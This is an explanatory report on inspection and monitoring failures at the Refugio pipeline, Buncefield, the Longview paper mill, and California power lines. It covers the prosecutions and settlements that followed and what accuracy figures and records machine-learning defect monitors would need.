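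The other 20% of depth measurements matter most for safety. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, one defect in ten is more than 10 points deeper than reported. The 2015 survey listed 80 defects with reported depths of 40–59%, so even a tool that met its specification would have understated about eight of them by more than 10 points.

The specification also puts no limit on how large those errors can be. If the errors followed a bell curve, 80% within 10 points would imply a standard deviation of about 7.8 points. An error of 42 points would then be more than five standard deviations from the average, and its probability would be less than one in ten million. Such an error occurred on a pipeline with fewer than 2,000 reported defects, so a bell curve was almost certainly the wrong model. The tool may have measured most defects about as accurately as those in the test pipe,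 and a few, perhaps those packed with magnetic rust, much less accurately.

The industry checks such claims with API 1163, a standard from the American Petroleum Institute. The 2005 text that PHMSA quoted covers the tools, the software and the people who analyze the data. Crews dig up some of the reported defects, measure them directly and compare the results with the tool's figures. The operator must pass the measurements to the vendor. If the differences exceed the specification, the two companies should look for the cause. They may then reanalyze the data, reject some or all of the results, or revise the specification.

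More excavations give a stronger test of a tool's accuracy. If a tool meets an 80% specification, about 80 of 100 excavated defects should be within tolerance, with a standard deviation of 4, so finding only 58 would be clear evidence of a problem. With only ten excavations, a tool that meets its specification will still have six or fewer defects within tolerance about 12% of the time.

Plains compared the 2012 survey with its excavations, but it counted overestimates as successes. It found that 73% of the excavated defects passed and concluded that the tool was within its specification. Overestimates are less dangerous, but counting them as passes raises the required pass rate to about 90%, because only one defect in ten should be understated by more than 10 points. A pass rate of 73% suggests that the tool understated defects far too often. In the same review, Plains predicted that no remaining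 defect would reach a critical depth or pressure before March 19, 2016, but the pipe burst ten months earlier.

Plains's procedures required staff to ask the vendor to reanalyze its data when there were large discrepancies. PHMSA found no sign that they had done so for Line 901. Plains had also had an earlier warning on Line 903, which Line 901 fed. Crews there had dug up a spot that Rosen had reported as 66% deep and found that it was 95% deep. A Plains employee told Rosen it was a "close call". Rosen reanalyzed the data and revised its estimate to 76%, still 19 points too low.

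Plains allowed for error when it assessed the spot that later burst. Its rule was to add 10 points to the reported figure, which raised the 2012 reading from 45% to 55%, and then project how fast the corrosion would grow. At the fast rate that PHMSA's consultant later estimated, 0.0166 inch a year, a defect would take about five years to go from 55% to 80%. The next survey was due in three years, so the plan looked safe. But the consultant also noted that, because of the tool's tolerance, Plains tried to repair defects reported at 40% or more. Crews repaired corrosion within six feet of the spot but did not repair the spot itself.

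### The verdict and the settlements

In September 2018 a Santa Barbara County jury convicted Plains of one felony and eight misdemeanors. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Plains All American Pipeline, L.P* (2024), the felony law covers anyone who knowingly causes an oil spill into state waters or "reasonably should have known" they were causing one. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that anybody at Plains knew how thin the pipe wall was. The Santa Barbara County District Attorney's *People v. Plains All-American Pipeline, L.P. Sentencing on Felony Conviction* described the felony as a failure to maintain the pipeline properly. Six of the misdemeanors concerned dead wildlife, one was for failing to follow the company's spill plan and notify emergency agencies, and one was for violating a county ban on oil spills.

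Pipeline & Gas Journal's *California Jury Finds Plains All American Guilty in Oil Spill Trial* (2018) reported that the jury acquitted Plains or could not agree on two other felony counts. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight it gave the inspection errors compared with the poor protection from rust. At sentencing in April 2019, the judge found that Plains knew or should have known that the pipe would rupture, calling the rupture "not a matter of if, but a matter of when". The fine was $3,347,650, which the Court of Appeal called the maximum, although prosecutors had asked for much more.

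Plains maintained that its operation of the line exceeded legal and industry standards, and the claim has some support. PHMSA's consultant concluded that Plains had apparently met the federal repair requirements, assuming that the 2012 depth figures were correct and that one remaining deep defect was a pit. PHMSA had also audited the integrity program in 2013. But its investigators found that Plains had not fully carried out the program and had never listed corrosion under insulation as a main threat. An operator can apparently make the repairs required for the reported depths and still have reason to know that those depths are wrong.

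The civil cases cost far more than the fine. In 2020 Plains agreed to change its national operations and to a federal and state settlement that the Justice Department valued at more than $60 million, including $24 million in penalties. A class action settlement in 2022 gave $184 million to people in the fishing industry and $46 million to property owners. In November 2024 the company settled with the California State Lands Commission and an insurer over the closure of an offshore platform that had depended on the pipeline, according to the commission's *State Lands Commission Achieves a $72.5 Million Settlement from Plains All American* (2024). Santa Barbara Independent's *New $72 Million Settlement Reached in Refugio Oil Spill Litigation* (2024) reported that Plains estimated its total costs at about $870 million.

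The platform case came closest to testing whether an operator can rely on a reputable inspection company. The commission wanted punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Plains replied that it had made an honest error despite regular inspections by Rosen. A Santa Barbara County Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the punitive damages claim in a tentative ruling three months before the settlement (*California State Lands Commission, et al., v. Plains Pipeline, L.P., et al*, 2024).

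The judge explained that the criminal verdict did not decide the matter, because "should have known" falls short of knowing. But other evidence could support an inference that Plains had consciously ignored the danger. The manager in charge of corrosion knew that corrosion under insulation was the most serious threat to the line. According to the commission, the 2012 data also lacked nine large defects that crews had measured in 2007, and Plains did not follow this up with Rosen. No jury weighed this evidence. In a related lawsuit with a different record, the same court had dismissed the claim for punitive damages.

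### If a learned system had sized the corrosion

Suppose an operator uses a learned system to estimate corrosion depth, and the system meets its ±10% specification but badly understates one defect, where the pipe later bursts. If the operator had chosen and checked the system carefully, the Mayflower ruling would help it answer a charge that it had not considered the risk. But ExxonMobil's defense rested on a published method that the regulator had endorsed. The federal rules told operators to follow recognized industry practices or to show through a reliable engineering evaluation that an alternative was equally safe. An early user of a new learned system may have no counterpart to the Baker Report and would then have to produce that evaluation itself. The ruling concerned only the duty to consider risks, so an operator that ignored a required repair could not rely on it.

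Refugio is the harder precedent for the operator, because a specification is an average over many pipelines. For example, a vendor might check its system on 1,000 excavated defects, 900 from ordinary pipe and 100 from insulated pipe. If the system is within tolerance for 85% of the first group and 40% of the second, it succeeds on 765 + 40 = 805 defects, or 80.5%, and the vendor can truthfully say that it meets an 80% specification. An operator whose pipelines are all insulated would get a tool that is outside tolerance for about 60% of defects.

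The operator is well placed to discover this, since it knows its pipe is insulated and owns the excavation results. A court that followed the reasoning in the State Lands case would probably ask whether the operator had compared the two. If it had and found nothing wrong, it would have a much stronger defense than Plains did against the accusation that it should have known. As at Marshall, it would still face cleanup costs and many damage claims even without fault, and any recovery from the vendor would depend largely on their contract.

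A machine learning system would also change the argument about causes that reduced ExxonMobil's liability. If an operator had collected inspection data but delayed analyzing it, an investigator could later run the same version of the model on that data, provided both had been kept, and see whether it flags the defect. A clear flag would make the delay look like a cause of the accident, while no flag would support the defense that succeeded in the Mayflower case.

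## Two storage tanks: a silent instrument at Buncefield in 2005, an ignored inspection at Longview in 2026

At Refugio the inspection understated the corrosion. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, control-room staff had no warning when a petrol tank overflowed in December 2005, because the level gauge had stuck and the backup switch did not work. At the paper mill in Longview, Washington, the company had a very clear warning about a tank but kept using it until it burst in May 2026 and killed 11 people. Investigators have not linked a machine learning system to either accident.

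### The gauge and the padlock

Buncefield, near Hemel Hempstead, stored fuel that arrived by pipeline. Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL), which the French energy company Total part-owned, was responsible for the site, but it had no operations staff, and Total's UK company ran the depot day to day. The official account of the causes is the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, from the site's two regulators, the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency.

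Tank 912 had an automatic gauge that measured the petrol level and sent it to a screen in the control room. The level alarms used the same readings. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the filling automatically if the petrol rose too far.

Petrol began flowing into the tank at 6:50 p.m. on Saturday, December 10, according to BTW Media, which follows the official account. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing a level too low to set off an alarm while petrol continued to flow in. At about 5:37 petrol began to escape through vents in the roof, and the switch still had not activated. By 6 a.m. more than 250,000 liters had spilled and formed a cloud of vapor, according to The Engineer's *Buncefield oil explosion costs companies £9.5m*. The cloud exploded just after 6:01, and the fire spread to 23 tanks and burned for five days. The blast injured 43 people but killed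 nobody, largely because it happened early on a Sunday. The judge who later sentenced the companies said that on a working day it might have killed tens or even hundreds of people.

The switch did not work because nobody had fitted its padlock. Maintenance workers could test the switch without overfilling the tank by moving a lever. Afterwards, a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop after a successful test to a position in which the switch would not respond to a high level. TAV Engineering, which supplied the switch, had not made this clear to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed and maintained it.

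The stuck gauge was less of a surprise, because it had been sticking on and off since a service in August 2005. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counted 14 faults in three months. Staff had given up logging them, and some used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks. Neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with the problem effectively. The operator had plenty of warning that the gauge was unreliable, although Buncefield is usually described as a case of instruments failing without warning.

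Simple software could have caught the fault that night. If 250,000 liters escaped in the last 23 minutes or so, petrol was entering at roughly 10,000 liters a minute. Even at half that rate, the tank would have taken in about 750,000 liters while the screen showed no change. A program that compared the pipeline's flow with the tank's level, much as Enbridge's leak software compared flows at Marshall, would have found the mismatch within minutes. A machine learning system trained on that autumn's data might have done worse, because it would have classed flat readings during filling as normal unless someone had labeled them as faults.

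### Five companies in the dock

In July 2010, after a four-month trial, a judge at St Albans Crown Court sentenced five companies. SHP Online's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation* reported that Total and British Pipeline Agency had pleaded guilty and the other three had stood trial, but The Independent counted British Pipeline Agency among the companies the jury convicted. The Independent's *Buncefield blast companies sentenced to pay £9m* listed each company's fine and costs.

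| Company | Role | Offenses | Fine | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the depot day to day | Failing to protect workers and the public; pollution | £3,600,000 | £2,600,000 |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Responsible for the site as a whole | Failing to prevent a major accident and limit its effects; pollution | £1,450,000 | £1,000,000 |
| British Pipeline Agency | Operated pipelines and storage at the depot | Failing to prevent a major accident and limit its effects; pollution | £300,000 | £480,000 |
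| Motherwell Control Systems 2003 | Installed and maintained the switch | Failing to protect people outside its own workforce | £1,000 | £500 |
| TAV Engineering | Supplied the switch | Failing to protect people outside its own workforce | £1,000 | £500 |

British prosecutors could charge the supplier and the installer at Buncefield, whereas the US statutes used after Marshall reached only the pipeline's owner and operator. Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect, as far as is reasonably practicable, anyone its work could endanger, whether or not they have a contract with it. TAV, which never ran a fuel depot, sold a safety device that could be left disabled without anyone noticing, and it did not explain how to prevent that. A vendor could face a similar charge if its learned system stops detecting hazards under some condition, such as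 a dirty lens or a missing data feed, and it does not tell its customers.

TAV and Motherwell's fines came to £2,000 of the £5.35 million imposed. English courts take an offender's means into account, and Motherwell had gone into liquidation, so the amounts reflect what a small vendor can pay more than how much it was to blame. The judge accused the companies of "slackness, inefficiency and a more or less complacent attitude to safety", according to PWE's *£9.5m Buncefield fines* (2010). *MP calls Buncefield blast fines 'an insult'* (Creedon, 2010) reported complaints that the sentences were too lenient. Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences* put Total's estimated liability for damages in civil claims at up to £750 million, about 200 times its fine.

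### Three inspections and no repair

The tank at Longview, known as G Tank, stood in a courtyard surrounded by workshops, offices and boiler buildings. It dated from 1987, when the timber company Weyerhaeuser owned the mill, and a former Weyerhaeuser engineer told investigators that the company had put it there because "that was the available area". It could hold 1.2 million gallons of white liquor at about 200°F. White liquor is a caustic liquid that breaks down wood chips into pulp. The tank had no outer barrier to contain a spill. These details come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), an interim update on an ongoing investigation.

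In July 2025 Nippon Dynawave Packaging, the Japanese-owned company that ran the mill, had the contractor Applied Technical Services measure the thickness of the tank's wall from outside with ultrasound. Large parts of the lower wall were thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor told Nippon that the tank was "not fit for continued service" unless repaired and recommended an internal inspection. Rush reported that it also said an entire ring of wall plates probably needed replacing.

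Liquid in a tank pushes outward on the wall, and the pressure increases with the depth of liquid above. The minimum wall thickness near the bottom is therefore roughly proportional to how full the tank is, so an operator can make a thin tank safer by storing less in it. If corrosion has left 70% of the thickness that a full tank needs, keeping the tank less than about 70% full restores the margin. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for existing tanks, API 653, gives the owner of a wall below the minimum three choices: repair the tank, limit how much it holds or take it out of service.

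Nippon did none of these. It had the same contractor measure the tank from outside again in October 2025 and February 2026, and both times large parts of the wall were still too thin. Drawing on the state investigation, Barab (2026) reported in *Mass Casualty Explosions Bring Record Penalties* that managers meanwhile discussed measuring the wall every month. They also asked their parent company, Nippon Paper Industries, for money to replace the tank in 2026 because it "had reached the end of its safe service life". After months of discussion, the parent told them to cut other capital spending first, and the managers gave priority to other projects.

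A lower fill limit would also have reduced the tank's capacity as a buffer. The mill needed G Tank partly to hold white liquor when another unit shut down unexpectedly, as it did on its last morning. At 1:55 a.m. on May 26 something went wrong in the digestor, the vessel where white liquor cooks the wood chips. By about 4:08 staff had stopped the flow from G Tank to the digestor, but liquor kept flowing into the tank, which was about 90% full by 6:22. Workers began arriving at around 7:00 for morning meetings in the workshops next to it, and at 7:09 it burst. The liquor killed all eight people in the electrical shop, two in the mechanical shop and one in the courtyard.

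Investigators have not yet explained why managers thought they could wait. The managers may have believed the tank was safe because it had not yet failed. The calculated minimum thickness includes a safety margin, so a wall can be below it for months without failing, and every uneventful month makes the inspector look overcautious. Taking more measurements can also feel like dealing with the problem. If a machine learning system had estimated wall thickness every day, the operator would have received some 300 warnings instead of three, and might have treated the daily estimates as its safeguard.

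### Who is answering for Longview

On November 20, 2026, the state's workplace safety regulator, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, cited Nippon for 75 violations and fined it $9,177,127 (*Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties*, 2026). The previous state record was $2.9 million. Of the 75 violations, 43 were for keeping the tank in operation unchanged after receiving the first report, one for each week Nippon did so. Another 20 concerned missing internal inspections or unresolved findings at 14 tanks, including G Tank, and the remaining 12 concerned the emergency response. A separate state agency added $961,000 in environmental penalties and costs.

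The department concluded that the liquid's pressure exceeded the strength of the thinning wall. The federal board has not yet named a cause and expects to publish its full report in spring 2027. According to OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026), the state attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation.

Washington's workers' compensation system is an obstacle to the victims' families' lawsuits. It pays benefits without proof of fault and in exchange shields employers from lawsuits over workplace deaths unless the employer deliberately intended the injury. Nippon's lawyers argue that this exception requires "actual knowledge that an injury to the plaintiff was certain to occur" and willful disregard of that knowledge, as quoted in KIRO 7's *‘They intended to keep a bomb’ of white liquor, attorney says* (2026). By early December Nippon had asked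 the court to dismiss two of the suits on this ground. The families' lawyer says the company knew that the corroded tank would injure or kill someone.

If the company's reading is right, a warning from a machine learning model would make the families' case harder than a contractor's warning does. A contractor can state flatly that a tank is "not fit for continued service," while a model might estimate a 30% chance of failure within a year, which is far from certainty. The state's case does not depend on certainty, since plain indifference to safety rules can be enough for a willful violation.

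This protection covers the employer but not other companies whose negligence contributed. One of the suits also names Nippon's parent companies, Weyerhaeuser entities and a neighboring paper company, according to OPB's *Newest lawsuit targeting Longview paper mill expands to nearby wood product companies* (2026). The article does not list Applied Technical Services, the contractor that had correctly warned about the thin wall, among the defendants. If the contractor had missed the problem, it would have been an obvious defendant. Under these rules, workers' families may find it easier to sue a vendor whose software missed a hazard than an employer who ignored one.

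### The duty to repair what an inspection finds

The main US rule on process safety is the federal Process Safety Management standard, and Washington State enforces its own equivalent. The standard requires operators to correct equipment that is outside acceptable limits before using it again, or "in a safe and timely manner" if they take measures to keep the process safe until then. This duty extends to monitoring devices, sensors and alarms, so the operator of a covered site must fix a gauge that sticks every week.

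The standard probably did not cover G Tank. It applies to a list of especially toxic or reactive chemicals above set quantities, and to large amounts of flammable material. White liquor does not burn, and its main hazardous ingredients, sodium hydroxide and sodium sulfide, are not on the list. The state based its main citations on the general duty to deal with recognized hazards and used API 653, which Nippon had adopted in its own procedures, to show what that duty required. The federal board is still studying the rules for paper mills. The US standard would not have covered Tank 912 either, because it exempts flammable liquids stored at atmospheric pressure without refrigeration.

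The gap probably mattered before the accident, although it did not spare Nippon a record fine. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2026) counted 303 boilers and other pressure equipment at the mill that were subject to regular certification, with more than 720 inspections in five years, all up to date. G Tank was not among them because it was not pressurized. None of the safety inspections the department listed from Nippon's purchase of the mill in 2016 until the accident concerned a storage tank.

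British law is less specific about repairs and in some ways stricter. The major-accident regulations in force in 2005 required an operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and the current version keeps that duty. A company accused of breaking the general duties in the 1974 act must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Prosecutors do not have to show that managers knew the equipment was faulty, so a company cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant of its monitor's condition. JURIST's *UK court fines 5 companies for roles in oil depot explosion* (2010) quotes a post-sentencing statement that urged company boards to ask whether they were "getting the right information" to be sure their safety systems worked.

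### Records that separate a blind monitor from an ignored one

Many monitoring systems record mainly their alarms. If a machine learning system of this kind had monitored both tanks, its log would have helped investigators at Longview but been nearly useless at Buncefield, because such a log is empty both when the monitor misses a hazard and when nothing is wrong with the tank.

| Records kept | Healthy tank | Buncefield | Longview |
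|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | None | None | Wall too thin |
| Sensor readings and flow data | Level changes with the flow | Level constant while petrol flows in | Thickness below the minimum |
| Faults, tests and decisions | Faults repaired | Repeated gauge faults, switch left without its padlock | Three reports received, tank still in use |

The most basic record is therefore the raw data, including the hours when nothing seemed to happen, together with an independent measurement to check it against. Keeping this record need not be expensive. One level reading a second for ten years is about 315 million readings, or about 5 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Photographs and ultrasonic scans take far more space, but an operator could at least keep the last two full inspections of each piece of equipment.

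Investigators would also need the model's score for each reading, including the low scores, and the software version and threshold in use that day. Without these, they could not tell whether the sensor produced bad data or the model misread good data. The first may be a maintenance failure, while the second suggests a fault by the vendor or whoever set the threshold. The Process Safety Management standard requires an operator to document the date of each inspection, the inspector's name, the equipment, the method and the result. It does not mention model versions or thresholds because it was written in the early 1990s with human inspectors in mind.

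The Buncefield switch shows that a log should record more than a passed test. It should also record the condition in which the tester left the equipment and when the equipment last responded to a real change. For a camera system, that could mean a daily check that the picture is sharp and the software still finds a known mark in it. Faults need their own log, which staff should not be able to abandon when the entries become repetitive. Software can keep counting a gauge's failures after people stop writing them down.

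In a case like Longview, the crucial records show who received the alarm, when they opened it, what they decided and who approved any delay. State investigators reviewed more than 40,000 documents and interviewed more than 70 witnesses. Emails and internal documents showed that managers had known about the tank and discussed the options. A signed report leaves such a trail almost automatically, but a dashboard warning may not, particularly if anyone can clear it with a click. A better system would keep a serious warning open until a named person had entered a reason for clearing it and a repair deadline, and it would alert someone more senior if the deadline passed.

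Operators have reason to dislike such records. The state could cite Nippon 43 times because it knew the date of the first report, and a log of every unheeded warning would make such counts easy. An operator could respond by asking its vendor for fewer alerts or by deleting data early, so a regulator or insurer would have to set what the records must contain and how long they must be kept. The vendor usually wants to keep them, because proof that it delivered a warning is its best defense. If the operator and the vendor each had to keep a copy, neither could quietly lose the evidence.

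## Power lines in California: image recognition, missed defects and wildfire liability

The managers at Longview had three reports that the tank wall was too thin. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the power company for much of northern and central California, had no report about the iron hook that started the 2018 Camp Fire, because nobody had looked at it closely enough. The fire killed 85 people. California's power companies have since moved much of their inspection to drones, and PG&E runs image-recognition software on some of the photographs. The published figures for that software show how often its flags are right, but not how many defects it misses.

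### The hook on tower 27/222

The Caribou-Palermo line brings hydroelectric power out of the Feather River Canyon at 115,000 volts. The Great Western Power Company finished it in 1921, and PG&E bought it in 1930. On tower 27/222, a C-shaped hook hung from a hole in a steel plate and held up a string of insulators, which kept a live cable away from the tower. The hook rocked in its hole when the wind blew. The plate was harder than the cast-iron hook and slowly cut a groove into it.

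By November 8, 2018, the groove was about 14/16 of an inch deep in a hook that had been 15/16 of an inch thick when new. The remaining metal snapped, the cable touched the tower, and the electric arc dropped molten metal into dry brush. The fire reached Paradise, seven miles away, in less than 90 minutes and destroyed about 18,800 buildings. PG&E agrees that the broken hook started the fire, according to ABC10.

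The hook lost about 0.009 inch a year over 97 years, slowly enough for any reasonable inspection schedule to catch the wear. PG&E also knew about this kind of wear, because its laboratory had photographed similar grooves in 1987 in hooks from another stretch of the original line. In June 2018 the laboratory examined worn plates from a different line and estimated a wear rate of 0.007 inch a year and a useful life of 97 to 100 years. Nobody then ordered a check of the company's other century-old hooks.

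PG&E's inspections had become less frequent. Its 1987 rules required three patrols of the line each year and a climb of 5% of the towers, so that every tower would be climbed within 20 years. In 1995 the company cut this to one ground inspection and one flight every two years. From 2005 it required a ground inspection every five years and a patrol in each of the other years. Crews would climb a tower only after certain kinds of problems. The line had frequent problems, including the collapse of five towers in 2012, but PG&E did not send climbers until September 2018, and then mostly to another section of the line. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported the state regulator's finding that crews had not climbed tower 27/222 since at least 2001, in breach of PG&E's own policy. According to NBC Bay Area, the regulator also concluded that a climb could have found the worn hook in time, and noted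 that inspectors found 13 dangerously worn hanger plates on the line after the fire.

Helicopter patrols were not an adequate substitute for closer inspection. In 2018 one inspector covered 1,708 structures on several lines in 5.7 hours, or 12 seconds each, including the flying in between. A 2001 patrol of the Caribou-Palermo line alone took about 10 hours. One recently retired inspector admitted checking only that the structures were upright. Even that is doubtful, because reports from 2013, 2014 and 2015 list checks of six towers that had been gone since December 2012.

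PG&E's inspectors said that nobody could have judged the wear from the air or the ground, but in January 2019 county investigators flew along the line and photographed worn hooks on three other towers. The original design left 3/16 of an inch between the hook and the top of its hole, so a larger gap meant metal had worn away. Software could apply that rule to a sharp photograph, but software trained on PG&E's own records would probably not have learned it. Engineers who reviewed the records from 2001 to 2018, for this line and comparable ones, found no high-priority reports of worn hanging hardware, so every tower with a badly worn hook would have gone into the training data as an example of a sound one.

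Closer inspections also missed defects. Crews who climbed about 80 of the line's towers in the autumn of 2018 failed to record problems that PG&E found on many of the same towers a few months later. NBC Bay Area reported that the federal judge William Alsup rebuked PG&E for missing heavily worn hooks on a neighboring line, 200 feet from the one that broke. PG&E had climbed the tower holding them and examined it by drone. Alsup had spotted the wear in telephoto pictures taken by a consultant for fire victims.

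### A guilty company and no guilty individual

In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of recklessly causing a fire. Prosecutors counted only deaths that they could tie directly to the fire. According to a summary of the grand jury's evidence, the company showed "a callous disregard" for residents' lives and property (KPBS 2020). PG&E was fined the maximum, $3.5 million (about $42,000 per manslaughter count), plus $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation, according to One News Page's *Profits over safety*.

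Prosecutors also considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence. Under California law, a company officer is criminally liable only for conduct that the officer took part in, or knew about and controlled. The wear had probably been visible for 50 years, and scores of employees could have noticed it, but nobody had recorded it. The division that maintained towers and the division that maintained wires each assumed the other was responsible for the hooks. PG&E often could not tell investigators who had made a decision or why.

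### What Waldo's precision leaves out

After the fire, PG&E added close-up drone and helicopter photography to its ground and climbing inspections, according to a PG&E procedure. Filsinger Energy Partners, an outside monitor, reports on the company's safety work to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The monitor's latest report, *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), describes how the company now uses the photographs.

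PG&E's main image-recognition system, Waldo, looks for connectors, the metal fittings that join wires, and identifies their type. The company uses at least 14 types, and three of them accounted for 65% of the fires that connectors started from 2021 to 2024. PG&E had no record of which poles carried which type, and paying people to search the old photographs would have cost too much. Waldo has processed about 300,000 poles in areas of high fire risk and marked about 160,000 locations as having high-risk connectors.

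In PG&E's tests, Waldo identified the three riskiest connector types with a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 79% to 94%. If those rates hold in use, between 9,600 and 33,600 of the 160,000 marked locations are wrong. Precision, like the excavation results at Marshall, covers only what was flagged. Measuring how many connectors Waldo missed requires its recall, the share of all real connectors of a given type that it finds, which corresponds to the probability of detection in other kinds of inspection.

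If the precision is 90% and each marked location is a separate pole, the same results are compatible with very different numbers of misses.

| | If recall is 95% | If recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Poles flagged | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Risky connectors missed | about 7,600 | about 61,700 |
| Share of the 140,000 unflagged poles with a missed connector | 5% | 44% |

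Filsinger Energy Partners do not report Waldo's recall. PG&E may have measured it, and people could estimate it roughly by checking 400 unflagged poles chosen at random. They would expect to find about 22 missed connectors in the left-hand case and about 176 in the right-hand case. At five minutes a pole, the check would take one person less than a week.

How much a miss matters depends on how PG&E uses the results. PG&E is considering using Waldo to choose poles where crews should clear the vegetation, so that a spark from a failed connector lands on bare ground. These poles are not currently cleared every year. Waldo does not judge whether a connector is failing. If PG&E uses it only to add poles to the clearing list, a missed pole is no worse off than before. Treating unflagged poles as safe and cutting back other work there would be riskier.

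### Looking for damage

Finding damage is harder, and PG&E is still testing software for it. In a research project, it tried about 230 models from 14 vendors on its own data, and it planned final tests for 2026. It is also testing whether software can flag problems such as cracks and contamination on a sample of components. PG&E told the monitor that the software would "augment, not replace" human inspections, either by preparing images for faster review or by choosing which images people see first.

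If people still examine every photograph, a low ranking from the software only delays the discovery of a defect. If they run out of time before they finish, or start to skim the low-scoring photographs, the company can miss the defect too. PG&E also expects software to be more consistent than people because it applies the same rules every time. That is an advantage, but it also means the software repeats its mistakes. A tired inspector may overlook a cracked insulator on one pole, while a model that cannot recognize that kind of crack will overlook it on every pole.

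Waldo's high precision won't carry over to serious damage, because serious damage is rare. In 2025 PG&E's aerial inspectors examined 266,810 distribution structures in high-risk areas and gave 621 of them the most urgent repair priority. If those were all the urgent cases, a model that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would have a precision of under 10%. It might still be useful for sorting pictures.

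The labels are another difficulty, because PG&E keeps revising what counts as a defect and how urgent it is. In 2024 it gave a lower priority to fuses that had lost some of their liquid, and the share of inspected structures with a second-tier tag for a damaged fuse fell from 0.76% to 0.09% the next year, although the fuses had not improved. A shipping lock left on a transformer in service stops the transformer from venting pressure. Inspectors did not have to report one in 2025 but must report it as urgent in 2026. Reviewers also cancelled 37,309 of the 268,702 repair tags they checked in 2025, mostly because they saw no condition that justified one. A model trained on the old tags would learn outdated rules and doubtful judgments unless somebody relabeled the pictures first.

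Some damage does not appear in pictures. PG&E does not run diagnostic tests on its overhead transformers and relies mainly on how they look from outside, so a transformer can decay internally for years before a camera or an inspector can see any sign of it.

San Diego Gas & Electric, the smallest of the state's three big private power companies, has used drones to inspect structures in its fire-prone areas since 2019. It has developed its own machine learning models to detect damage in the images, but qualified electrical workers assess the pictures and decide what needs repair. As at PG&E, how well this review protects against missed defects depends on whether the workers see all the pictures or only those the software selects.

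### The wire between the towers

A pilot project on PG&E's transmission lines measured how much an inspection can miss before software is involved. Ordinary drone inspections concentrate on the towers, but in 2025 the company also photographed 1,550 spans, the stretches of wire between towers, on seven lines totaling about 180 miles. The drones took pictures from both sides roughly every 50 feet, sharp enough to show individual strands of the wire.

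The pilot found 2,044 splices, the joints where two lengths of wire meet. Regular drone inspections of the same spans had found 774, or 38%. The true share may be even lower, since the pilot probably missed some splices too. PG&E also opened 85 new maintenance tags for conditions that its regular inspections had not recorded. Seven had the most urgent priority, and six of those were in the middle of a span.

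Filsinger Energy Partners does not distinguish splices that were outside the frame of the older photographs from those that reviewers overlooked. Many were probably outside the frame, because regular inspections take few pictures between towers, and no software could have found those. PG&E plans to look into using Waldo on mid-span splices, which would help only where drones have photographed the whole wire.

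PG&E and the engineering consultancy Exponent have started to measure misses directly. Thurston, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Analytics for Asset Management*, compare drone inspections with traditional ones by looking at how long equipment survives after an inspection. If equipment often fails soon after one type of inspection has passed it, that type is probably missing defects. The method needs no artificial test pieces, but it counts only the misses that end in failure, so inspections that passed the hook on tower 27/222 would have counted as successes for decades. The conference abstract gives no miss rates, although it acknowledges that the relative effectiveness of the two methods had not been quantified until recently.

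Some defects start fires after an inspector has found them. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed 39 of the company's preliminary investigations of fires that its equipment started between March and September 2025. In two of the fires, the failed part already had an open repair tag, so detecting more defects would not have prevented them. One tag was 12 days old. The other, for a badly installed clamp, dated from 2021, and inspectors had gone back in three successive years and recorded no change.

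PG&E's record has nonetheless improved. Its equipment started 879 fires in 2025, down from 1,382 in 2021, and none of the 2025 fires grew beyond 100 acres. Image recognition has contributed little to this improvement so far. Two other measures work even when nobody has found the defect. The monitor estimates that PG&E's fast-trip settings, which cut the power within moments of a fault, reduce ignitions by 65%. PG&E also cleared vegetation around 3,956 transmission structures in 2025, after calculating that 84% of the reportable transmission fires from 2021 to 2024 had started within 50 feet of one.

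### An idle line above Altadena

The Eaton fire of January 2025 killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. On August 4, 2026, after an 18-month investigation, county fire officials blamed electrical arcing on an out-of-service Southern California Edison tower. Two arcs in quick succession dropped burning material that set the grass below on fire within 12 seconds, according to ABC News' *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). Edison had earlier acknowledged that its equipment was probably involved.

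The line on that tower had last carried power in 1971. A dead line can become live if it runs beside a working one, because the magnetic field of the working line induces a voltage in it. A fault can increase that voltage by sending a surge of current through the working line. Edison reported that a fault several miles away increased the current in the four active lines through the canyon at around the time the fire started.

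Edison had inspected the idle line. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison towers in the Altadena fire zone had known 'ignition risk'* (2025) found seven open work orders on it at the end of 2024, with descriptions as short as "Connector" and "Insulator". The most serious came from an aerial inspection on May 9, 2024, which found a hardware problem on a tower about 400 yards from where the fire is suspected to have started. The problem was given the top priority, meaning an immediate risk. A crew went out the same day and decided it needed no repair, but nobody closed the order. The newspaper also found open orders to clear vegetation at two neighboring towers on active lines, marked as ignition risks since June 2023. Edison said those orders should have had a lower priority.

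Neither the reported findings of the county investigation nor the work records that the newspaper described mention image-recognition software. Such software would have been little help with the underlying hazard, because a photograph can't show that a line everyone considers dead will carry current during a fault miles away. Finding that out takes an electrical study. PG&E did such studies for its own idle lines in 2025, modeling faults on the parallel live lines. It then cut eight idle lines into shorter sections, took field measurements to check that this had worked, and removed eight other lines it no longer needed.

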